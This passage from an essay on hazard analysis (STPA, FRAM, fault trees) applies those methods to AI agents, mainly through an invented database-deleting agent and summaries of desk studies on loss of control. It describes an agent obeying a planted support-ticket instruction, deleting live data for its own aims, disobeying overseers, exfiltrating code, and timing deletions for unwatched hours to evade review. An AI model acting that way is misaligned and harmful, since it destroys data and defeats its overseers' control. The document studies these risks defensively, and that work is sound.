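- L-3: Outsiders obtain customers' personal data.
- H-1: Data still in use is missing from the production database. [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: The company has no separate copy from which to restore that data. [L-1]
- H-3: The database holds personal data that the company should have erased. [L-3]

The hazard was first stated as the agent being able to erase the records without anyone else's consent. This wording would not pass Leveson and Thomas's review, because they want hazards to describe the whole system without naming any component. Naming one makes it easy to overlook other causes, such as a careless engineer, who could also bring about H-1.

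The next step is to draw a control structure. In a small version, the engineer controls the agent, the agent controls the database, and a backup service controls the copies.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback and other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Agent | Assign a task, stop a task | Agent's reports, database alarms |
| Agent | Database | Search, delete dataset | List of tables, ninety-day usage log, support tickets |
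| Backup service | Backup copies | Make a copy, erase an old copy | Job status |

The accountants are missing from this table. They know that the company still needs the order history, but no channel passes this information to the agent. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the structure can expose such flaws. They also warn against confusing control with obedience. For example, the first row means only that the engineer can tell the agent to stop, and the agent might not do so.

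Analysts then go through each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. The table below does this for "delete dataset".

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The agent does not delete personal data when its retention period has ended | H-3 |
| Given | UCA-2: The agent deletes a dataset while someone in the company still needs it | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: The agent deletes the old copy of a dataset before the new copy is complete | H-1, H-2 |
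| Stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-4: The agent, deleting old records in batches, continues past the cut-off date | H-1 |

The last row applies only because this deletion runs in batches, since a command that takes effect all at once has no duration. Each entry also needs a context, because deleting a dataset is often what the engineer wants. The context must describe the real situation, not what the controller believes. If UCA-2 said that the agent deletes data it wrongly takes to be unused, the analyst would have assumed a cause too soon and might never consider others, such as hijacking.

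Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. In 1993, the Air Force similarly had analysts disregard two-person control at first. Analysts can also invert each entry to get a requirement. UCA-2, for example, becomes the requirement that the agent must not delete a dataset while anyone in the company still needs it.

The final step explains how an unsafe control action could come about. Here are two loss scenarios for UCA-2.

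In the incomplete feedback scenario, the usage log is accurate but goes back only ninety days, and the accountants last opened the order history table eleven months ago. The agent's process model therefore wrongly treats the table as unused, and the agent deletes it.

*Planted instruction.* The agent treats an attacker's text in a support ticket as part of its task and deletes the table.

With only a small addition, the method also covers attacks. At each point in the control loop, analysts also consider how an adversary could inject, falsify, intercept or block information. The company can therefore use one analysis for both errors and attacks, whereas the Defense Department analyzes inadvertent and unauthorized launches separately.

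The fire and the silent backup failure are in the fault tree but not in this STPA example's table for "delete dataset". The analyst would find the backup failure by going through the backup service's own commands. The fire is harder to find because, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge, a control structure doesn't usually show how close components are or how a fire could spread between them. Two copies in the same server room may therefore look safely separate in the control structure.

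The STPA example also contains things that the tree lacks. UCA-1 is missing from the tree because keeping too much data doesn't destroy any, so the company would need another tree for L-3. UCA-3 depends on the order of events, which an ordinary AND gate doesn't record. Most usefully, the tree reduces the agent's mistake to a single event, a, while the STPA scenario traces it to two causes the company can fix, a ninety-day log and a missing link to the accountants.

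Neither analysis so far includes the agent that deletes data to lower the storage bill. An analyst could add it to either one, but the steps above don't make that likely.

### Thomas's formal procedure

The scenario step is the least structured part of STPA. John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with Nancy Leveson, reports a complaint that it "feels ad-hoc" compared with the table of unsafe control actions. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) proposes a stricter procedure that sorts scenarios into four classes by where in the control loop the problem arises. The accompanying table applies these classes to UCA-2.

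| Class | General form for UCA-2 | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller | The agent's information correctly shows that the data is in use, but the agent deletes it | Training rewarded low storage bills |
| 2. Feedback | The data is in use, but the agent's information doesn't show this | The log covers only ninety days |
| 3. Control path | The agent gives no command to delete the data, but the database receives one | Another program uses the agent's credential |
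| 4. Controlled process | The database receives no command to delete the data, but the data disappears | The database automatically expires old tables |

Thomas gives a matching form for each of the other types of unsafe control action, making sixteen forms in all. The analyst fills in the names and then looks for causes, including some that involve a failure and some that don't.

Class 1 is especially useful for AI agents because the analyst has to explain why a controller with correct information would still give a harmful command. Thomas suggests looking at the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, process model, interpretation of inputs, internal state and other inputs. He counts the end states the controller aims for among its responsibilities, and he allows for a controller that develops or changes these itself. The agent with the storage bills fits under responsibilities,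 and an agent that knows the data is in use but obeys a planted ticket fits under other inputs. An analyst who follows the procedure is therefore much more likely to list all three routes to the loss.

Thomas has analysts look for solutions as soon as they have the broad scenarios, before they search for detailed causes. In a companion tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), he recommends refining a scenario further only if they haven't found a solution. This could save a lot of work with an AI agent, since nobody can list everything that might cause a model to delete a table. If the storage system blocks every deletion until it is approved by a person who has checked with the data's owner, the company has some protection whatever the cause.

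The Mars Polar Lander case shows how the procedure could expose a gap. The Class 1 form describes a controller that shuts off the engines even though the landing sensor correctly indicates that the craft is in the air. An obvious remedy is to allow a shutdown only while the sensor is reporting a landing. The real software lacked that requirement, and according to Thomas the original safety assessment missed the omission because it relied on methods that look for failures. However, Thomas already knew why the lander had crashed, so the example doesn't test whether the procedure would have found the gap beforehand.

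His other evidence is a list of fourteen applications between 2016 and 2024, in fields from nuclear power to software at Google. He reports that the procedure revealed previously overlooked critical scenarios in every one, and that results depend less on who does the analysis. But he doesn't give the number of new scenarios or any measure of agreement between analysts. A second analysis of a complex system will often reveal scenarios that the first missed, whatever the method, so a fair test would have another team repeat the older procedure on the same system.

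The claim about consistency is plausible for the broad scenarios, because two analysts who start from the same unsafe control action will write nearly the same four sentences. It is less convincing for the detailed causes, because Thomas's simplest way to find them is to ask people who know the system, and different people will give different answers. He acknowledges that the procedure takes longer to teach and says it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

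### Evidence on completeness

Leveson and Thomas write that the four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete". This is reasonable as a claim about the classification, because a command is either given or not given, and one that is given can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But an analyst can consider all four types and still miss most of the unsafe actions that belong under them. For example, UCA-2 covers any dataset that anyone still needs, and the company may not know everyone who needs one.

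The STPA Handbook reports that in every comparison its authors know of, analysts using STPA found all the causes that older methods had found, along with many others, often involving software or no failure at all. In some evaluations, the system had already had an accident that the analysts hadn't been told about, and only those using STPA found its cause. This is a good test because the accident provides an answer that doesn't depend on the analysts' opinions. But the handbook gives no counts for these comparisons, and its authors have an interest in the method's success.

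Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes automatically, and compared the results with an STPA of the same system that Sulaman had already published with others. They concluded that the two methods gave similar results. They had set out to compare the methods qualitatively, so the study does not measure how many hazards each one reveals. Sulaman's work on the STPA may also have influenced what the team looked for in the FMEA, which would make the results look more alike.

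Other reviewers have preferred STPA. Teikari's 2014 report for the Finnish research centre VTT found that practical experience with STPA had been very positive and that in some systems it had revealed faults that older methods had missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors it over functional hazard analysis, which starts from the ways a system's functions could fail. The paper compares how the methods work and what requirements they produce, so it supports choosing STPA for software-heavy systems more strongly than it supports any claim that STPA's lists of scenarios are complete.

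A quarry case shows where STPA can fall short. *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, by Baumgart and Punnekkat, applies the method to a fleet of driverless vehicles that carry rock. A central system directs the fleet, and an operator can request remote control of one vehicle. Even in a simplified version, a first brainstorming session produced a list of 15 unsafe control actions. In one, the central system releases a vehicle to remote control without a request, and the vehicle may then move with no one controlling it.

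Baumgart and Punnekkat argue that STPA cannot find scenarios that involve combinations of commands, cascading failures or changes of state, because it examines one command at a time. They propose adding Petri nets, which are mathematical models of how several processes change state together, to check whether all the machines agree on who is in control.

The same problem could affect the database agent. Suppose the agent shortens the backup period from a year to a day, and a week later deletes a dataset that it thinks nobody uses. The company could recover from either command alone, but not from both. The analyst can record this hazard, because Leveson and Thomas allow the context of an unsafe control action to include previous actions. The entry could say that the agent deletes a dataset after shortening the backup period. But nothing in the table prompts the analyst to think of that pair,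 and with thirty commands there are 900 ordered pairs.

Most of these studies apply each method in only one or a few analyses, so it is hard to tell whether a better result came from the method or the team. A stronger test is to have several teams analyze the same system separately. The overlap between their lists then gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios they all missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

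Suppose one team lists n₁ scenarios, another lists n₂, and m scenarios appear on both lists. The estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

In an invented example, the first team lists 40 scenarios, the second lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so its 30 are probably about half of all there are to find, which gives an estimated total of 60. Together the teams found 50, so about 10 remain that neither found. Any company that can afford two teams could do this calculation.

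The estimate assumes that the teams' successes are independent and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Both teams will find the obvious scenarios, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. A small overlap is therefore good evidence that the lists are incomplete, but a large one may only mean that both teams missed the same scenarios. The similar results that Sulaman and colleagues found are ambiguous for the same reason. Giving the teams different methods should help, since a team using a fault tree is likely to miss different scenarios from a team using a control structure.

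The teams must also agree on what counts as one scenario. If one team lists "the agent deletes data in use" and another splits this into five cases, the second list is longer but may contain nothing new. Scenario counts are therefore of little use for comparing lists written at different levels of detail.

### Language models as scenario generators

Thomas says the formal structure allows some automation of the scenario step. Filling in the sixteen forms is clerical work. Suggesting detailed causes is harder, and a language model might help there because it can produce suggestions much faster than an engineer can.

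A test of such a model should measure at least the share of its scenarios that experts accept as valid and the share of a trusted reference list that it reproduces. A model that produces a very long list can do well on the second measure while giving the security team many useless suggestions. A model may also reproduce a reference scenario from memory. For example, if asked about a spacecraft's landing legs, it may recall the published account of Mars Polar Lander. Some of the comparisons that Leveson and Thomas describe hid a known accident from the analysts, but this works for a language model only if its training data contained no account of the accident.

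Ten lists from the same model are not independent, so the overlap formula would overstate how complete they are. The risk is greater if that model also runs the agent under study. A model that fails to treat a ticket as a threat while deleting tables may also leave out that threat when asked for scenarios. It makes sense for the human team to write its own list before reading the model's, so that it is less likely to repeat the model's omissions.

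### What a stopping rule can guarantee

The methods differ in when they stop the analysis. Boeing's contractors extended each branch of a fault tree until they could readily support a failure probability with evidence. The Air Force stops at the lowest level at which it can rate feasibility and completion. In Thomas's procedure, the analyst has covered the broad scenarios after completing all four classes for every unsafe control action. The analyst can stop refining any scenario that has a satisfactory solution.

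Boeing's rule works poorly for an AI agent because it requires failure rates. Engineers had these for the missile's electronic parts, but nobody has a dependable rate for how often an agent misreads a usage log, so the analyst has no clear place to stop. Thomas's rule doesn't require such numbers. It also lets a reviewer who knows little about databases see whether the analyst has left a form blank.

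A completed set of forms can guarantee that the analyst has considered every part of the model consistently, but not that the model matches the company. For example, the control structure above leaves out the release pipeline, although the agent has credentials for it and could use them to release code that empties the database the following night. The analyst could notice this under Class 3, since the new code would be another source of deletion commands, but only if someone on the team remembers that the agent can release code. Checking the control structure against a full list of the agent's credentials would reveal the omission in minutes, and the company would have to repeat the check whenever someone gave the agent new credentials.

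## Desk studies of AI agents and the ground rules they set

Researchers outside an AI developer usually can't check a control structure against the credentials the agent really holds, as an engineer at the company can. They have instead tried these methods in desk studies, using published descriptions and filling the gaps with assumptions. Many of their findings depend on those assumptions.

In an earlier study, *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) examined whether STPA suits AI systems. They applied it to a Dutch model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian insulin controller that learns each patient's doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They spoke to people who develop or use such systems. For each system, they drew three boundaries around activities such as collecting data or using the finished product, which gave them nine control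 diagrams.

The steps of STPA carried over with few changes, but the list of losses took more thought because people disagree about which harms from AI should count. For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues listed six losses, including creativity, diversity and reputation, and none was a death or injury. They also had trouble drawing a boundary around a model itself. An STPA boundary should enclose things that someone can control, and although developers choose a model's training data and architecture, they don't control what it learns.

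Many of the causes they found were gaps in communication between teams. For example, people building a model often use a dataset that another group collected earlier, and have no way to tell that group about problems. Similarly, the company's accountants had no way to tell the database agent what they needed.

None of the three systems was an agent. The insulin controller came closest because it works without a person approving each dose, but it can only give insulin.

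### The ground rules in three studies of agents

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a language-model agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and has access to secret code. The scenario, in which nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, comes from *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, by Korbak and colleagues (2025). (A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.) Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then followed one loss, the loss of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. The hazards came from a threat model that Mylius assumed the company already had, so the study did not test whether STPA would have found them.

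Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wanted a reusable list of prompts for the scenario step. STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is the theory of accidents behind STPA. They considered only the simplest control loop, in which people oversee a process that contains an AI system. They left out managers and regulators, interactions between several AI agents, AI systems acting as the controller, and people who try to subvert the system. To try out the prompts, they imagined an intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb plots.

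Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent inside a generic frontier laboratory, one that develops the most advanced models. They based the laboratory on safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They applied STPA, FRAM and Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which looks for gaps in a description of how an organization intends to run a system. In their definition, people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm.

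| Ground rule | Mylius | Barrett and colleagues | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The AI company, with the internet outside | The human overseers, the process containing the AI, and the links between them | The AI developer as an organization |
| Agent's permissions | Run experiments, read and write code files, browse the web | Vary by system; in the example, read chats, news and intelligence data | Write code, run shell commands, use some internal systems |
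| Safeguards assumed to work | The company has already tested its safeguards, and a weaker monitoring model never deceives it | None | Standard safeguards exist, but any of them may have gaps |
| Time window | Deployment only, with no set response time | Operation only, with no set response time | People must act in time to prevent serious harm; human review comes about 30 minutes after the agent finishes |
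| Losses in scope | Six, of which one is followed through | Any; in the example, a bomb exploding in a crowded area | Six, with a focus on intellectual property and human control of the codebase |
| May the model act against its operators? | Yes | Yes, but the study excludes hostile people | Yes in the STPA, no in the FRAM |

These rules would produce different lists for the database agent. Barrett and colleagues' rules cover the agent that tries to keep storage bills low but exclude the planted ticket, because a hostile person wrote it. Mylius examined only the theft of intellectual property, which would leave out a deleted order history because deleting data doesn't reveal it to anyone. The deletion would instead fall under another loss on Mylius's list, the loss of operational capacity.

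Carlucci and colleagues define losses from the developer's point of view. They treat deaths, or the loss of human control over critical infrastructure, as losses to society, which they place outside the system. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes but argue that mixing losses to the developer with losses to society would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. The developer they describe designs its security to resist unsophisticated insiders and criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or nation-states.

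### What happens when one rule changes

Suppose an analyst studies the database agent under these rules. The boundary includes the whole company. The agent may delete tables and change backup settings, and no safeguard is certain to work. The analysis covers a single task, counts only the permanent loss of records, and assumes the agent has no aims of its own.

The starting list has two scenarios. In one, the agent deletes the order history by mistake because nobody told it about the accountants. In the other, it deletes the table because it obeyed a planted ticket. Each row below changes one rule and keeps the others.

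| Rule | Change | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Enclose only the agent and the database | The missing link to the accountants disappears as a cause |
| Permissions | Add credentials for the release pipeline | Adds the release of new code that empties the database |
| Safeguards | Assume that an engineer checks every deletion with the data's owner | Removes both scenarios |
| Time window | Cover a year instead of one task | Adds a shortened backup period in one task and a deletion in another |
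| Losses | Count days without orders | Adds a deletion that the company repairs from backups after two days |
| Agent's aims | Allow aims of its own | Adds the deletion of live records to lower the storage bill |

The agent and the database are the same in every row. The narrower boundary is especially misleading because the mistaken deletion stays on the list but looks like a fault in the agent alone. The company might then replace the model and leave the accountants as cut off as before.

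The rules also interact. If an engineer checks every deletion, extending the window to a year adds nothing, because the engineer would stop the later deletion too. An analyst who tested the window only under that assumption would wrongly conclude that the window's length hardly matters.

Carlucci and colleagues similarly dropped two draft patterns from their FRAM analysis. They dropped one, in which data leaked as a side effect of ordinary work, because the safeguards they had assumed made it unrealistic. They dropped the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. They reported both decisions, so a reader who doubts the safeguards can restore the data-leak pattern.

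The researchers treated the company's policies as fixed during a single coding task, but as a source of danger over weeks and months. Staff grant one exception after another to the agent's permissions and remove alarms that have never caught anything. The amount of code grows while the review rules stay the same. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, so several safeguards weaken together. An analysis of any single task would miss this gradual weakening.

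### Causes outside the model

In one of Mylius's scenarios, a security team detects an attempt to send out secret code but delays shutting the agent down, because the research is urgent and the team lacks authority to overrule the research leadership. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, and nothing checks whether the memory is empty.

The delayed shutdown supports the case for STPA more strongly than the memory bug does. An engineer using FMEA would have a good chance of finding the memory bug, because it is a component failure, but would be less likely to find that a security team had too little authority. Mylius compared the results with the original safety case sketch, which Korbak and colleagues had not meant to be exhaustive, so it is unsurprising that a longer analysis found more. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might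 find the same causes.

The wording of the hazards may have narrowed the search. All four of Mylius's example hazards have the agent as their subject, against Leveson and Thomas's advice. An analyst working from them could easily overlook the possibility that an employee posted the code online.

In several of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the agent disobeys. In one, it doesn't flag conversations when a flag would identify the speakers, because it was trained to value privacy. In another, the overseers order the agent to flag every use of a certain word. The agent learns that this would overwhelm the human staff with false alarms, so it ignores the order. The overseers notice and enforce the order, which makes a real plot more likely to go unnoticed.

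The second of these cases challenges the view that safety means obedience. The immediate danger comes from overseers who don't understand why the agent disobeyed. But letting an agent choose which orders to follow would also be unsafe, because overseers may not be able to tell a well-founded refusal from a harmful one. The prompts lead an analyst to both possibilities but give no way to tell which one the agency faces.

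Carlucci and colleagues began their STPA with six losses: intellectual property, adherence to the company's ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue or shareholder value, legal standing, and human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase. They then identified eight hazards, paraphrased here.

- H-1: The AI system has more permissions than its task requires.
- H-2: AI-generated work enters the company's systems without effective independent checks.
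- H-3: Critical monitoring data reaches people only after automated components have filtered it.
- H-4: The safeguards don't match the model's real capabilities or autonomy.
- H-5: The AI system's task goes beyond the uses for which the company has validated it.
- H-6: The AI system works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene.
- H-7: The system under evaluation influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data.
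- H-8: The company can't safely roll back or shut down the AI system because too much depends on it.

Several of these apply to the database company. Its agent holds credentials for the release pipeline, which it doesn't need for removing unused data (H-1). H-6 applies because an agent that issues one command a second can issue 1,800 in the half hour before a person looks at its work, and one command is enough to delete the order history.

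The control structure in this STPA has three controllers (the oversight team, the software engineer and the agent) and seven commands. Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 unsafe control actions from these, then used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios. The scenarios proved too detailed to use, so a separate instance of the model sorted them into general types. The text gives about 30 types, but the table lists 35. The researchers checked the scenarios but warn that the model's help could have skewed which ones they considered.

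One of these types concerns an ordinary emergency stop. If someone halts the agent between the destructive and constructive halves of an operation, the system may end up worse off than if the agent had finished. For example, the database agent might have erased the old copy of a table but not yet completed the new one. A company that plans to rely on a stop button therefore needs to know what state a stop would leave the data in.

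FRAM produced three patterns besides the slow weakening of policies. When the company installs a new model, the agent's behavior changes suddenly, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. As the agent's code accumulates, mistakes in it can become part of the tests that later work has to pass. And because reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, they tend to confirm what the agent says it did instead of judging the code independently. The same could happen to the manager who approves a deletion after reading the agent's report that a table is unused.

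None of these patterns requires an agent with aims of its own. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues say that an agent deliberately working against its controls would violate that assumption. They also had to override FRAM's assumption that technology's performance varies little, because the performance of AI agents does vary.

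### Gaps in what developers publish

A hazard analysis requires knowing who is responsible for each command. To find out how much of this is on the public record, Carlucci and colleagues wrote a single description of their generic laboratory from existing law and documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They turned the description into a control model with 21 rows, each of which should list a controller, a command, a process and the feedback.

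They found about 50 gaps. The published documents are fairly detailed about day-to-day enforcement, such as access controls and code review, and most of the gaps there concern numbers, such as whether a 30-minute delay is short enough for an agent that works this fast. The documents have much less on who sets policy and who coordinates the different controls. Four commands appear with nobody named to carry them out:

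- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model if confidence in it falls far enough
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours for an imminent threat

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the risk assessments, summaries and incident reports, so an outsider might expect to learn who is responsible for them.

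Feedback is also missing from five of the 21 rows, including both rows for the executive safety officer, who decides on scaling up models and can authorize temporary deployment before a full audit. The public record therefore doesn't show how this officer would learn that a decision had turned out badly.

A related gap is that the documents don't say who writes and updates the rules that software enforces. They describe four enforcement mechanisms, including access controls and lists of permitted commands. At the database company, engineers might add a permitted command each week for a year, each time for a good reason. Reviewers would see every change, but nobody would be responsible for checking whether the whole list still made sense.

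Carlucci and colleagues also report that the documents name someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. However, their own table says the safety officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. A more defensible claim is that the documents name no one to pause or restrict a model already in use when confidence in it drops. That is still a serious omission, because people would have to work out during an emergency who has the authority to act.

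These are all gaps in the public record, and Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that they exist in practice. A laboratory may have an internal owner for every command but not publish this. But the description combines material from several developers, so a control that only one of them has disclosed can fill a gap for all of them. A single company's published documents would probably leave more rows incomplete. The total of 50 also depends on how finely the analysts divided the gaps.

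### What a study on paper leaves open

The desk studies describe scenarios and give a general idea of their consequences, but they do not estimate likelihoods, which Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk also requires. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because estimates from public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They leave the ranking to staff at a developer who can see its incident histories and know its reviewers' workloads. Until then, a delayed shutdown and a corrupted table have equal standing on the list, even if one happens far more often than the other.

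A desk study also can't establish that a model, or the people working with it, would behave as a scenario describes. Barrett and colleagues explain how an agent that values privacy could fail to flag a bomb plot, but they didn't train or test one. Reviewers plausibly trust an agent's explanation too much, but someone would have to watch them review code to find out how much. This limits the FRAM analysis most because it could model work only as documents describe it, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge.

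Studies inside a company can give better evidence of practical value than a list of scenarios for an imaginary laboratory. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That conclusion rests on a judgment about what would have happened, and John Thomas, a developer of STPA, co-wrote the account. Mylius suggests that AI companies run similar pilots with one or two people, compare the results with the risks they already know about, and record the cost.

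Other analysts might not produce the same lists. Carlucci and colleagues expect they wouldn't, because choosing losses, boundaries and controllers takes judgment. Rismani and colleagues say analysts' values also affect the result. The published lists do differ. Mylius studied an agent that writes code inside an AI company, as did Carlucci and colleagues, and each study lists six losses, but only four match: intellectual property, reputation, money and legal standing. One study lists 18 hazards and the other eight, at different levels of detail, so the overlap formula can't be applied to them.

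Agreement between the studies is weak evidence. Both include a shutdown that comes too late, but lateness is one of STPA's standard questions, so almost any team would have included it. The researchers also influenced one another. Sean Fillingham worked on both the 2025 study by Barrett and colleagues and the 2026 one, and both teams thank Mylius for help.

None of the four studies had a second team repeat the analysis. Repeating the analysis of a generic laboratory would take fairly little work, because the description is public and the second team would not need access to a developer's systems. If two teams started from the same description and ground rules, any differences between their lists would come from the analysts.

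## Estimating how likely a scenario is

The desk studies left out likelihoods, which analysts usually calculate by splitting a scenario into steps, estimating the probability of each step, and multiplying those probabilities. This works reasonably well for breakdowns and mistakes, but the result can be badly wrong when the person or agent causing the loss reacts to the safeguards.

### Multiplying the steps

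Take the agent that deletes live records to lower the storage bill. Suppose the company holds every deletion in a queue for an hour, so that an engineer can cancel it before it takes effect. All the figures here are invented. On 5 occasions a year, the agent tries to delete a table that someone still needs. Technical feasibility is 0.9, because the database accepts nine in ten of its commands. Completion without intervention is 0.2, because one time in five no engineer looks at the queue within the hour. The expected number of losses is

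5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.9 a year

This is an average count, not a probability. If the five attempts are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.18)⁵, or about 63%.

The company then puts more engineers on call, which cuts the last figure to 0.02. The estimate falls to 0.09 losses a year, or about one every eleven years. Because the estimate is a product, it falls whenever any step gets harder, so it reflects safeguards that the Air Force's lowest-step rating would leave out.

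But the 0.2 is an average over the week. During office hours someone nearly always checks the queue, and early on Sunday morning nobody does. If c(t) is the chance that a deletion issued at time t goes through, the two cases are:

- Agent that acts at arbitrary times: 5 × 0.9 × average of c(t)
- Agent that chooses its moment: 5 × 0.9 × maximum of c(t)

An agent that can read the on-call schedule can wait for Sunday. The probability of completion then rises toward 1, and the estimate toward 4.5 losses a year. The extra engineers may not help at all, because if they leave even one hour of the week uncovered, the agent can wait for that hour. The calculation would then give 0.09 losses a year when the real figure may still be close to 4.5, about fifty times higher.

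The 4.5 is an upper limit, because the agent may not know the schedule or its task may end on a Thursday. The error also depends on the type of safeguard. If the database refuses every deletion until a person approves it, the agent has no uncovered hour to wait for, although it might look for an account that doesn't need approval.

### Attackers who adapt

Security analysts faced this problem long before AI agents. Rowan cites a National Research Council committee's report, *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011), which advised against using probabilistic risk assessment, the formal version of the calculation above, "at this time". The committee's main reason was that nobody had a comprehensive way to define the strategies a "malicious, creative, and deliberate adversary" might use or their chances of success.

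The committee still recommended structured analysis, including some techniques from probabilistic assessment and creative ways of inventing attack scenarios. It thought these could help the National Nuclear Security Administration, which guards U.S. nuclear weapons and materials, spend limited money well. It also recommended that sites regularly track what information an adversary could obtain. For the database company, that would include checking whether the agent can read the on-call schedule.

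Some researchers defend putting numbers on attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that numbers make mistakes easier to find. Analysts who predict a tenfold rise in damage know they must revise their model if damage stays flat, whereas hardly any result could disprove a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes a case for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on those that feed into it. Analysts can build one without any record of past catastrophes. Even if the network predicts poorly, building it makes them spell out what would have to be true for the event to happen.

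These are good reasons to write a model down, but they do less to justify trusting its output. The committee would probably have agreed with much of this, since it wanted the techniques but not the final probability.

Adversarial risk analysis is more direct: analysts estimate what an attacker wants and expects, then work out what he would choose, instead of giving him a fixed success rate. In the database example, they would replace the average of c(t) with the agent's choice of hour. This requires some idea of the adversary's goals. Analysts can guess a thief's goals fairly well, but the company doesn't know that its agent has been trained to care about storage bills.

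### Asking experts about cyberattacks

The most detailed numerical work on AI risk concerns people who use AI to commit cybercrime. SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has led much of it, starting with a pilot study of a single step in an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. They told the experts to start from 25% without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty and estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve each one.

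The researchers invited twenty experts. Seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The average estimate rose to 30–35% for models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Murray and colleagues reported large disagreements between experts, some of which may have come from haste, since the experts had fifteen minutes per puzzle, including two and a half for the final answer.

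Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then modeled nine complete attacks. For each, they calculated

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers divided an attack's chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics. Experts estimated the chance of each step succeeding, assuming the previous one had. This accounts for links between steps, provided the experts can judge them. The experts also gave a range for every figure. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew values from those ranges and recalculated the damage each time, producing a spread of possible results instead of one number.

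For a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The nine made estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then made new ones. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability per factor, a full set was 50 estimates, each with a range and an explanation. The researchers left out factors that were already very likely without AI, but the process still took weeks or months.

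The experts varied widely in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance of their estimate from the group's average had a mean of 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

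The work was too slow to repeat for the other eight attacks, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimate them while playing five imaginary experts. On the ransomware attack, which human experts had also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounds these gaps, so the human and model estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

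AI at its October 2025 level increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two. Murray and colleagues think the reductions arose partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The language model also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the averages, so the apparent reductions are at least partly a product of the method.

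Nobody has yet checked the results against real attacks. Criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks, so even the estimates for attacks without AI are uncertain. Agreement between people and a language model doesn't show that the estimates are right, because both could be wrong. The researchers plan to register predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI. They also predict a substantial rise in ransomware attacks that both steal and encrypt data once AI models can solve every task in a benchmark called BountyBench, and security firms could check this prediction. For now, they recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

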